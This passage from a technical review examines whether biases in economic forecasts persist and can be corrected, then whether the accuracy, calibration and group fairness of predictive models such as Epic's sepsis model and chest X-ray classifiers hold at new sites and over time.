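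Frydman and Tabor also used an algorithm to search for breaks instead of choosing the periods themselves. It found a significantly positive slope only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974. Joshua Stillwagon (2026) used a different method on data from 1969 to 2016 and, according to Tabor's *Dispatch*, found a significantly positive slope only after 1999. Both results contradict a constant slope, but they differ on when forecasters reacted too little.

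### Competing explanations

Economists still disagree about why the errors were predictable and why the pattern changed. Their explanations imply different things about whether a past bias is likely to continue.

Some economists think forecasters are partly irrational. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) found that individual forecasters typically react too strongly to news, even though the average forecast reacts too weakly. This can happen when each forecaster overreacts to the news they have, but the average moves too little because most of them haven't seen the others' news. If overreaction is a stable habit, it should persist, and Stillwagon found it among individuals in every period he identified. But Hajdini and Kurmann note that other researchers report that the result depends on the years studied and on how they treat extreme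 forecasts.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko instead blame limited information. A forecaster who gets news late, or can't tell a real change in inflation from noise, is right to adjust gradually, so forecasters can be rational even though the errors of the average forecast are predictable. A constant delay would produce a constant slope, but the inflation results don't show one. The delay could vary, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko report that how people form expectations depends on economic conditions. But if people follow inflation more closely when it is volatile, the slope should have been smaller in the 1970s, and Frydman and Tabor's estimate was larger.

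Learning could explain biases that fade. Suppose average inflation rises from 2% to 6%, and forecasters raise their forecasts by a fifth of the remaining gap each year because they can't yet tell whether the change will last. Their forecasts are four percentage points too low at first and still 1.3 points too low after five years. A test on those years would show a clear bias, though the forecasters may have been learning as fast as the evidence allowed. Lovell suggested in 1986 that learning might make the failures temporary. Croushore describes a similar cycle in which forecasts get worse, forecasters improve their models and the errors shrink again.

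Hajdini and Kurmann show that forecasts can look biased even when forecasters have nothing left to learn. In their simplest model, the economy switches between two regimes, and everyone knows the current regime and the odds of a switch. Take an example in which next period's inflation will average 1.8% if the present regime continues and 0.45% if it ends, with a 70% chance that it continues. The best forecast is

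0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 1.4%.

While the regime continues, inflation will be about 0.4 points higher than forecast on average. When it ends, inflation will be about 0.9 points lower than forecast. These errors cancel only if the record contains both outcomes in the expected proportions.

The Mexican peso is a well-known real case. In the early 1970s Mexico kept its exchange rate with the dollar fixed, but traders in the forward market, where people agree today on the price of a later exchange, valued the peso below the official rate. They looked wrong for years, until Mexico let the peso float in 1976 and it lost almost half its value. A test that ended in 1975 would have counted a reasonable allowance for devaluation as bias.

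Regime changes may account for only part of the inflation record. Hajdini and Kurmann fitted a larger model of the US economy, in which monetary policy switches between regimes. Their test did not clearly reject rational expectations with full information, but the model's periods of over- and underreaction generally didn't match those in the surveys, and the policy changes contributed little to them. Hajdini and Kurmann see this as a reason to try models with more kinds of regime change or other theories of expectations.

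A preference for erring on one side could explain many failed bias tests on output forecasts, but it is also hard to reconcile with the inflation record, in which forecasts went from too low to too high. A constant preference wouldn't by itself cause that switch.

Frydman and Tabor think the important changes are unforeseeable. In *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty* (2022), they model inflation with shifts that don't recur, so nobody can estimate the odds of the next one from past data. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, which has known odds, from uncertainty, which doesn't. Rational forecasters in such an economy can still make systematic errors, and the size and direction of those errors will change at unpredictable times. An earlier paper, *The Contingent Expectations Hypothesis* (2013), supports this view with the philosopher Karl Popper's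 argument that if human knowledge grows, nobody can know today what people will only learn later.

This account fits the shifting slopes, but it is hard to test because it would also fit many other patterns. Frydman and Tabor's main evidence against recurring regimes is that the breaks they found don't repeat. But fifty years of data contain only a few large changes, so a regime that returns every forty years would look much the same as one that never returns. A longer record will eventually show how often a bias comes back if regimes recur, but if they don't, the next bias could have either sign, and more years of past errors won't help predict which.

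## Did biases found in past forecasts help to correct later ones?

Corrections based on past bias usually made professional forecasts of inflation, output and unemployment worse. They worked much better for interest rates, which forecasters overestimated for decades. Economists disagree about how much the failures prove, partly because tests of this kind can miss a real bias.

### How the test works

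At each date, the analyst estimates the bias from the errors known by then and adds that estimate, k̂, to the next forecast:

corrected forecast = original forecast + k̂.

The analyst then compares the RMSE of the corrected and original forecasts. A recursive window uses all errors up to each date, while a rolling window uses only recent ones, such as those from the last ten years.

Suppose the n errors behind the estimate had a bias of b and a standard deviation of σ, and the next forecast has a bias of b′. If the errors are independent, the expected squared errors are

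without correction: σ² + b′²,

with correction: σ² + (b′ − b)² + σ²/n.

The last term is the error added by estimating the bias from a limited number of past errors. System B, which forecasts arrivals at the hospital's emergency department, was two patients too low on average over 100 days, and its errors had a standard deviation of 3. The table shows the expected squared error if the hospital adds the estimated bias to later forecasts.

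| Later bias | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 patients too low | 13 | 9.1 |
| 1 patient too low | 10 | 10.1 |
| None | 9 | 13.1 |
| 2 patients too high | 13 | 25.1 |

The correction neither improves nor worsens accuracy when about half of the bias remains. If the hospital adds only half of the estimate, that point comes when about a quarter remains. So when a correction fails, some of the old bias may still be present, but too little for the correction to help.

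### Forecasts of inflation, growth and interest rates

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) borrowed this approach from research on stock returns. Financial economists had found that simple measures, such as the ratio of share prices to dividends, seemed to predict returns, but they had estimated the relationship from the full record, which no investor had at the time. In 2007, Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal repeated the predictions using only the data available at each date, and almost all the predictability disappeared.

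Eva and Winkler took average forecasts of 12 economic variables from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). They also took forecasts of eight interest rates and three gaps between rates from Blue Chip, a survey that mainly covers interest rates. All the forecasts were for three quarters ahead. They estimated each bias from the first 40 quarters, then updated the estimate every quarter using all the data up to that point (a recursive window). To judge which gains could be luck, they generated 10,000 artificial records in which nothing predicted the errors.

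They tried several corrections. One uses Coibion and Gorodnichenko's finding that revisions to the average forecast tend to be too small, so if forecasters have just raised their prediction, this correction usually raises it further. A simpler correction adds the average past error to the forecast. The table shows how much each correction changed the squared error, so a negative number means the forecasts improved.

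| Variable | Correction based on revisions | Correction based on average past error |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | +2.3% | +41.6% |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | −1.5% | +7.3% |
| Real GDP growth | +11.9% | +4.0% |
| Unemployment rate | +25.1% | +2.9% |
| Federal funds rate | −20.3% | −6.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | +0.1% | −29.5% |
| Yield on Baa-rated corporate bonds | −5.2% | −40.2% |

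Adding the average past error to forecasts reduced accuracy most for the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. This was probably because the first ten years of data came mostly from the 1970s, when forecasters underestimated inflation. The correction then raised their forecasts for the 1980s, which were already too high.

The correction for real GDP growth failed in a different way. It helped for a while after the 2008 financial crisis, when forecasters were slow to lower their forecasts. In 2020 they cut their forecasts sharply, the correction cut them further, and output then recovered faster than even the original forecasts had implied. The size of the pandemic shock alone can't explain why the corrected forecasts did worse than the originals, because the same shock affected both.

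In the table, correcting for past biases improved forecasts of consumer price inflation overall, but most of the gain came in 2021 and 2022, when forecasters reacted too slowly to rising prices. Between 2007 and 2020, the correction made the forecasts worse.

Correcting for past bias worked much more consistently for interest rates. Adding the average past error to later forecasts improved them for all eight rates but worsened them for 11 of the 12 other economic variables. Rates fell over several decades, and forecasters kept underestimating the fall. The same correction failed for all three gaps between rates, perhaps because forecasters overestimated both rates in each pair and the errors largely cancelled.

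Even when a bias was stable, a more elaborate correction could improve forecasts less than a simple one. When Eva and Winkler used the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which estimates a slope as well as an average, the gain for the ten-year yield fell from 29.5% to 5.4%. Ten-year rolling windows didn't generally help either, because the extra noise outweighed the gain from adapting faster.

Individual forecasters had another stable bias. Those who were above the average in one survey tended to be too high in the next, and those below it too low. Correcting for this improved the individual forecasts of all 23 variables, by 1% to 21%. The bias may arise because forecasters gain from standing out, so they move away from the average more than their information justifies. This incentive doesn't depend on whether inflation is rising or falling, which could explain why the bias lasted.

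Household inflation forecasts show how a long-lasting bias can end. From about 1990, the average answer in the University of Michigan's survey overestimated inflation for two decades, and a correction based on past errors steadily improved accuracy. But after 2020, inflation rose much faster than households expected. Over the whole evaluation period, the correction reduced the squared error by only 3%, while a correction calculated with hindsight would have reduced it by 24%. In a newer household survey that began in 2013, the hindsight correction would have reduced the squared error by 25%, but the one available at the time increased it by 10%.

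### Corporate profits and the choice of official figures

Croushore tried to correct the SPF's forecasts of US corporate profits as a share of GDP, made between 1971 and 2023 for the quarter in progress. Whether the forecasts needed correcting depended on which version of the official figures they were compared with.

| Figures used as the outcome | Average error, percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
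| Third monthly release ("first-final") | 0.05 | 0.157 |
| First annual revision | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| Last figure before a major change in method | 0.20 | below 0.001 |
| Latest figures | 1.21 | below 0.001 |

The profit share ranged from about 4% to 12% over these years, so an average error of 1.2 points is large. The same forecasts pass the bias test against the first-final figures and fail it badly against the latest ones.

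Croushore estimated the bias in rolling windows of five and ten years. In the basic version, he added the full estimate to the forecast every quarter. He also tried adding only half of it, and correcting only when Rossi and Sekhposyan's rolling-window test found bias. The next table shows the change in RMSE for the basic version and for the most cautious one, which combined both restrictions. Each cell gives the five-year result first, then the ten-year result.

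| Figures used to estimate the bias | Figures used to judge the result | Basic correction | Cautious correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest at each date | First-final | +39%, +33% | +10%, +9% |
| Last before a change in method | First-final | +23%, +17% | +3%, +4% |
| First-final | First-final | +5%, +3% | 0%, 0% |
| Latest at each date | Latest | +2%, −7% | −1%, −2% |

RMSE understates the damage relative to Eva and Winkler's measure. A 39% increase in RMSE is a 93% increase in squared error.

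Much of that loss seems to come from measuring the bias against one set of figures and judging the corrected forecasts against another. Government statisticians revised the profit share upwards over the years, so old forecasts looked too low against the revised data. The correction raised new forecasts, which Croushore judged against figures that the statisticians hadn't yet revised. When he used first-final figures for both steps, the loss fell to between 3% and 5%.

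Estimation noise could explain some of the remaining loss in accuracy. If the forecasts had no bias and the errors were independent, the σ²/n term would raise RMSE by about 2.5% with 20 quarters of data and 1.2% with 40. Croushore attributes the loss to bias that changed dramatically from one window to the next. The cautious version avoided this loss mainly by leaving most forecasts unadjusted.

No correction improved the forecasts when Croushore judged them against first-final figures. One RMSE ratio in his results, 0.067, would mean a 93% reduction in error, but it looks like a misprint for 1.067, since the other ratios in the same set lie between 1.03 and 1.23.

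The corrections helped only when forecasts were measured against the latest version of the data. The best one reduced RMSE by 7% (p = 0.002). Statisticians kept revising the data upward for long enough to make the pattern useful, so this correction may have predicted their later revisions rather than corrected a mistake by the forecasters.

### The case for testing on the full record

Correcting for a bias can make forecasts worse by chance, even when the bias is permanent. Suppose a forecaster's quarterly errors are independent and have a constant bias of one-fifth of their standard deviation. On a 40-year record, the zero-mean-error test detects this bias about 72% of the time. If the analyst uses the first ten years to make an initial estimate of the bias and then corrects each later forecast, the correction will increase the squared error in about a quarter of such records.

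Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, show that both kinds of test have the same false alarm rate in large samples if the analyst uses the right critical values. The out-of-sample test usually has less power to detect a real relationship because splitting the record discards information. They argue that economists have therefore misread failures of this kind, usually concluding that a relationship which appears in the full record but not in an out-of-sample test is probably spurious.

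They compared the tests on a simulated relationship like those in exchange-rate studies, using between 30% and 70% of the record for the first estimate. The in-sample tests had more power in every case they tried.

Out-of-sample tests also don't prevent data mining, in which researchers try many predictors and report only the best. A researcher who sees one predictor fail out of sample can try another. When Inoue and Kilian adjusted the critical values for the number of predictors tried, in-sample tests still usually had more power than out-of-sample tests. The exception was when they compared a two-sided in-sample test with out-of-sample tests that used a recursive window. Which had more power then depended on the case.

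Structural breaks don't necessarily favour out-of-sample tests. If a predictor works for only part of the record, an in-sample test will eventually detect it as the record grows, but an out-of-sample test may not. Inoue and Kilian mention one exception, where the effect changes sign halfway through and the two halves cancel exactly. They call this a curiosity because it requires a precise coincidence. But US inflation forecasts came close, with opposite biases before and after 1980.

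Diebold co-designed the standard test to compare the accuracy of two forecasts. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), he notes that many economists instead use it to choose between models, for which he recommends simpler comparisons on the full record. He largely rejects the idea that out-of-sample analysis guards well against overfitting, though he thinks it can be useful for learning how well different methods predicted in the past.

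These objections apply most strongly to the claim that a failed correction proves there was never any bias. They matter less to someone deciding whether to correct the next forecast. Inoue and Kilian themselves say that out-of-sample tests seem well suited to some real-time forecasting problems.

### A correction that worked

Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, improved professional forecasts of both inflation and growth by letting the correction change with economic conditions. Their machine-learning model predicts the outcome as

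α + β × survey forecast + a weighted sum of other information.

If forecasters already make the best use of public information, α is 0, β is 1 and the other weights are 0. The other information came from several hundred economic and financial series, which the researchers condensed into about 70 predictors. They used only data published before each survey's deadline. A penalty on large weights usually set most of the weights to zero.

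Every quarter, the algorithm estimated the weights on one stretch of past data and checked them on the stretch just before the new forecast. It also chose the lengths of both stretches. The model performed poorly when the researchers instead used ordinary cross-validation, which divides the quarters at random. Random division lets the algorithm choose its settings partly by how well later quarters predict earlier ones.

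From 1995 to 2018, the squared error was 15% lower than that of the SPF's median forecast for inflation and 12% lower for growth. From 2013 to 2018, when forecasters repeatedly expected too much inflation and growth, the reductions were 37% and 18%.

The biases varied widely over time, and so did the information that helped to correct them. But the weight on the median SPF forecast was well below 1 in most periods, averaging only 0.40 for inflation and 0.45 for growth. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that forecasters relied too heavily on their own judgement compared with public data.

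Their model did no better than the professionals in the recession of 2007 to 2009. They also gave it a special rule for growth forecasts before recessions, based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. They justify the rule with research published by the mid-1990s, but they designed the model after seeing the outcomes for the whole period, so Inoue and Kilian's warning about data mining applies here too. The website *Bias Tracker* publishes updated forecasts based on the same general method, now with a recurrent neural network, so economists can compare them with later outcomes.

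Bianchi and colleagues also found that the simpler correction, based on forecast revisions, made out-of-sample predictions considerably worse. This failure is compatible with the success above because a bias can change too much for a fixed correction to work and still be partly predictable from other information.

### Low power or unstable bias?

Eva and Winkler accept that an out-of-sample test has less power when the bias is stable and the analyst has the right model of it, but they reply that researchers can rarely be confident of either. They think the failures more likely occurred because the biases changed, so a forecaster would have had to predict the next change as well as measure the old bias.

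Their strongest evidence comes from corrections calculated with hindsight. They estimated each revision-based correction from the full record and applied it to the years after the first 40 quarters, which removes most of the disadvantage that Inoue and Kilian describe. The squared error still rose by 0.5% for real GDP and fell by only 0.3% for unemployment. If these forecasts had a stable bias of this kind, it was too small to matter for accuracy.

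The size of some losses also suggests instability. If the errors are independent and have no bias, correcting by the average past error should raise the squared error by only about 1% over a 40-year record. Overlapping forecasts might raise that to about 5%. The losses for real GDP (4.0%) and unemployment (2.9%) are consistent with noise around little or no bias, but the 41.6% loss for the GDP deflator is much too large to explain this way.

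Eva and Winkler also argue that if small samples were the problem, the corrections should have worked better on individual forecasts, which are far more numerous. The results were still mixed, but this is weaker evidence against the small-sample explanation than it seems, because hundreds of forecasters who miss the same recession tell us little more about the average bias than one does. The interest-rate results are more convincing, because the same method detected large biases that persisted even though the Blue Chip record is about 20 years shorter than the SPF's.

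### What a faded bias implies about a pass

How long a passed bias check remains reliable depends on how often unbiased forecasters become biased. We can't learn that rate from cases where a bias found in one period is gone in the next, because they show only that biased forecasters can recover.

Tests that correct forecasts for their average past error reveal little about new biases. If that average is close to zero, the corrected forecast is almost identical to the original, so the two are about equally accurate whether or not a bias appears later. The results therefore depend mostly on cases where the estimated bias was large.

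Some biases also seem to fade when nothing has changed. A test with low power detects a small bias mainly when chance makes it look larger, so the next estimate will usually be smaller. A bias can also seem to fade if the original result was a false alarm and the bias never existed.

The two-state model of biased and unbiased systems shows why the direction of change matters. As before, half of all systems start out biased, the test has 80% power, and the yearly rates of change are invented.

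| Biased systems that recover each year | Unbiased systems that become biased each year | Chance of bias three years after a pass | Chance of bias three years after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 26% | 82% |

A researcher who followed only the systems that failed would see many biases disappear in either of the top two rows. But if no new biases develop, a three-year-old pass is still good evidence, because a system that passed has a 4% chance of bias, compared with 11% for an untested system. If new biases develop as quickly as old ones fade, the pass is no longer informative. In the bottom row, where systems neither lose old biases nor develop new ones, both passes and fails remain informative.

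Bias in inflation forecasts seems to have been unstable in both directions. Croushore's earlier work implies that a test of the SPF's full record in the mid-1980s would have found no significant bias, but according to Rossi the forecasts then remained too high on average until about 2000. Household expectations also changed direction after 2020. In these cases, passing a bias check on past data would have been weak evidence about the following years.

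The bias in interest-rate forecasts, by contrast, persisted. Someone who found in the late 1990s that forecasts of the ten-year yield had been too high would have been right to expect the same error in later years. If a system's biases are that stable, a large enough check of its past errors helps predict its future ones. But neither Croushore nor Eva and Winkler counted how many forecasts became biased after passing a test, so their results don't show how long a pass usually remains informative. Measuring that requires retesting the systems that passed as well as those that failed.

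## Do fairness and calibration results for predictive models hold at new sites and in later years?

Researchers can retest AI models that passed their initial checks. They can follow one model through several hospitals, or train thousands of models and test them all on data from a new place. In such studies of models that output a score or a class, accuracy usually holds up best, calibration often gets worse, and differences between groups are the hardest to predict.

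### One sepsis model at several hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to US hospitals, released a model that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

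In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported the model's performance in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration was also poor. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

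These results were much worse than Epic's own. With 405,000 encounters, sampling error can't explain the difference, but the definition of sepsis may explain part of it. Epic's definition relied on treatment and care, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, while the Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria. One of them said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise. Economists had a similar problem when a forecast passed a test against one version of the official figures and failed against another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of this first version at different hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

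In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched to it.

| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Alerted patients who develop sepsis |
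|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, so the model's ability to rank patients carried over well, but a given score did not mean the same thing at each site. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's cut-off of 14.

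All four systems had tuned the model first, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. The alerts could also have affected which cases counted as sepsis, because a case counted only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. A large effect is unlikely, because the sepsis rate stayed close to its historical level at every site.

The model's performance varied with each group's sepsis rate, and Wong and colleagues found no major departures from that pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity. These results are only partly reassuring because they compared AUCs and typical scores, and a model can have the same AUC for two groups while its alerts miss more cases in one of them.

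Models that read medical images also perform unevenly on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, reports that the true positive rate stayed above 85% in most tests on such data, but specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears) fell by as much as 24%.

### Accuracy on familiar and new data

A few sites can't show whether models that do better before release also do better afterwards. To find out, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source and again on data from elsewhere, then fitted a straight line through the results:

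Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data).

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to move. The R² in the table is the share of variation in new accuracy, measured on this scale, that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
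| ImageNet photographs | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

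A high R² doesn't mean accuracy stays the same. Suppose the line has a = −0.5 and b = 1. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data then gets 78% on new data, and one with 95% gets 87%. The second model is still more accurate, so the original test was useful for choosing between them. But a developer can't calculate the drop without testing some models on the new data.

Miller and colleagues tested models that detect breast cancer in tissue slides and found that accuracy at familiar hospitals did not reliably predict accuracy at a new one. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Guessing would score 50% on this task, so the original test couldn't show which models would be useful there. The variation remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. They attribute the shift largely to differences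 in how hospitals stain and scan tissue.

The correlation can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and many irrelevant features can together be enough to make the models that are most accurate on familiar data the least accurate on new data. A model can use irrelevant features to fit the noise, and those features may behave differently elsewhere.

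### Calibration on distorted data

Calibration carries over less well than accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ordinary neural networks with several methods meant to give them better-calibrated probabilities:

- *Temperature scaling* divides a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data so that the network's confidence fits its accuracy there.
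- *Ensembles* average the predictions of ten networks trained separately.
- *Dropout* averages many predictions from one network, each made with a random part of it switched off.

The researchers then made the test data progressively less like the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced some of the input categories with random new ones. Each cell in the table gives the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered data sets, then the 75th percentile, both in percentage points.

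| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7, 28.8 | 10.2, 16.4 | 9.7, 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9, 18.0 | 7.2, 12.9 | 11.3, 14.9 |
| Ensembles | 3.7, 11.0 | 3.2, 5.3 | 10.0, 14.1 |
| Dropout | 3.4, 17.4 | 4.3, 10.9 | 8.5, 11.6 |

Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated predictions on familiar data and still helped on distorted photographs, although ensembles usually did better. On the advertising data, it was worse than no correction.

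In *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021), temperature scaling corrected calibration much less effectively on corrupted photographs than on clean ones. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, it reduced the expected calibration error by four-fifths, from 1.5 points to 0.3, which would pass most calibration checks. For the same networks on corrupted photographs, it reduced the error by only about a quarter, from 14.8 points to 10.7.

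Accuracy fell from 96% to 70% on the corrupted photographs. A network's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its expected calibration error (ECE), so confidence must have fallen too, but not by the right amount.

Calibration error does follow a pattern of its own. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, over a wide enough range of shifts, it rises with the share of wrong answers. For some families of models a simple power law fits well,

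ECE = a × (error rate)^k,

where a and k differ between families. Across a broad set of image classifiers, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that the more accurate ones tend to have lower calibration error.

These findings are less useful before release, because the power law requires the error rate on the new data, which nobody has yet. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good results on familiar data usually don't lead to good calibration on shifted data. In their test on handwritten digits, the method with the lowest accuracy on familiar images gave by far the best probabilities once the digits were strongly rotated. But most of this evidence comes from artificially distorted images, and a hospital or lender may face milder changes.

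### Group gaps at new hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of gaps between patient groups before and after models are moved to new sites. The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, some to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, and others to identify clear X-rays. They then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

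The researchers measured gaps by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. For the three diseases, the gap was the difference between two groups' false negative rates. For clear X-rays, it was the difference in how often the model wrongly declared ill patients healthy. For each of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, they correlated the models' results in Boston with their results elsewhere.

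| Result | Correlation between Boston and elsewhere |
|---|---|
| AUC | High in all 16 combinations |
| Group gap | 0.5 or more in eight, weakly positive in three, negative in five |

For predictions of fluid around the lungs, the correlation between models' fairness gaps by age in Boston and at the other hospitals was 0.98, so a developer who chose the fairest model in Boston would have chosen well for the other hospitals. The correlation was −0.50 for predictions of a collapsed lung when the gaps were measured by sex and race combined, and models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. A developer with only the Boston data couldn't have known whether the fairest model there would also be fair at other hospitals.

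The negative result is less general than it sounds. Its p-value of 0.0044 implies that the correlation used only about 30 data points. Stanford's was the only outside dataset that recorded patients' race, so the results involving race cover only one transfer, from Boston to Stanford.

One model passed a fairness check on the Stanford data but failed it in Boston. It had learned to recognize clear X-rays from the Stanford data, where the gap between how often it wrongly cleared ill women and ill men was −0.1 percentage points and not statistically significant. In Boston it wrongly cleared ill women more often than ill men, with a gap of 3.2 points. Its error rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. A guarantee that covers changes in the mix of groups wouldn't have prevented this. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional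 Stability*, derive guarantees that hold for any proportion of women and men, for example, but they assume, among other things, that the distribution of cases within each group stays the same.

Yang and colleagues also tested eight rules for choosing a model before using it on new data. They applied each rule to the models with good accuracy, then compared the chosen model's fairness gap on new data with the smallest gap among those models. Across 42 combinations of data set, task and group, choosing the model with the smallest gap on familiar data was not the best rule on average. Choosing the model whose internal representations revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps on new data.

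The p-value for this comparison is about 10⁻⁹⁴, far smaller than 42 combinations could produce. It probably comes from the 1,000 resamples the researchers drew from those combinations, and it overstates the evidence. The rule still needs testing on other kinds of data.

Passing one fairness check can also make it harder to pass another. Among the models that recognized clear X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration error. The correlations ranged from −0.45 for sex and race combined to −0.85 for age. An auditor who checked only error rates would have preferred the models whose probabilities varied more in reliability across groups.

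### Group gaps in other states and later years

In census data, results hold better across years than across states. *Retiring Adult* (2021) used a large US household survey to build several prediction tasks. The main task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and others included predicting whether a person has public health insurance or a job. The data cover all 50 states from 2014 to 2018, which makes it possible to train a model on one state or year and test it on another.

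An uncorrected model trained on the whole country predicted a high income more often for white people than for Black people, by 17.7 percentage points. Setting a separate cut-off for each group reduced the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. The corrected model would pass a check for demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates.

When the researchers corrected a model in one state and tested it in the other 49, its accuracy and the gap between groups both varied widely and unpredictably, so parity in the first state did not ensure parity in another. Asiaee and Aryan showed that demographic parity can fail when base rates change, and the base rate here, the share of people with high incomes, differs between states.

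The gap hardly changed over time. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate each year, but those that satisfied parity in 2014 still did in 2018. One likely reason is that selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so rising wages alone could lower accuracy without changing the gap. That can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers report similar results for their other tasks and fairness criteria.

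This is good evidence that a model that passes a group check can still pass it four years later. However, the evidence comes from a period of steady economic growth, and nobody acted on the predictions, so they couldn't change the outcomes.

Uncorrected gaps can last much longer. A model trained on data from 1994 correctly identified 58.0% of white high earners and 46.5% of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 points. A model trained on 2018 data from more than 30 times as many people had a gap of 14.8 points. The two data sets come from different surveys, so the increase may not be real, but training on the newer, larger data set did not remove the disparity.

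### When outcomes exist only for selected people

All of these studies needed outcomes for the new cases. In practice, people often learn an outcome only if someone first made a particular decision. A lender sees whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. If its model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers in one group, those errors won't appear in the lender's records, however long it monitors them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It affects hospitals too, because they have test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test.

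*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a model's error at a new site when outcomes are missing in this way. The method requires records and some outcomes from the original site, but only records from the new one. An invented example shows why both the missing outcomes and the change of site matter.

Suppose the original hospital has 800 younger and 200 older patients. Doctors order a blood test for half of the younger patients and a fifth of the older ones, so the hospital knows the outcome for 400 younger and 40 older patients. The model's average absolute error is 0.10 for younger patients and 0.30 for older ones. At the new hospital, half of the patients are older, so the true average error there will be 0.20.

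| What the analyst corrects for | Estimated error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 |
| Who gets tested | 0.14 |
| The new mix of patients | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.20 |

The full correction gives each tested patient a weight:

weight = (share of such patients at the new site / share at the original site) × (1 / chance of being tested).

Each tested older patient has a weight of (0.5/0.2) × (1/0.2) = 12.5, compared with 1.25 for each tested younger patient. The 40 tested older patients therefore make up half of the total weight, and a few unusual cases among them could change the estimate a lot.

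To reduce this instability, Ulichney and Coston use a second model to predict how large the original model's error will be for each kind of patient. They average these predictions over the patients at the new hospital, which requires no outcomes. To correct this average, they subtract the predicted errors from the actual errors for the tested patients at the original hospital, weight the differences as above, and add their average. With this technique, called *double machine learning*, mistakes in the weights and in the predicted errors multiply. If each is wrong by 10%, the remaining bias is roughly 10% of 10%, or 1%.

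The method depends on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to test doesn't depend on the outcome.
- Patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of the outcome at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the original hospital has some chance of being tested.
- The original hospital has enough patients like those at the new one.

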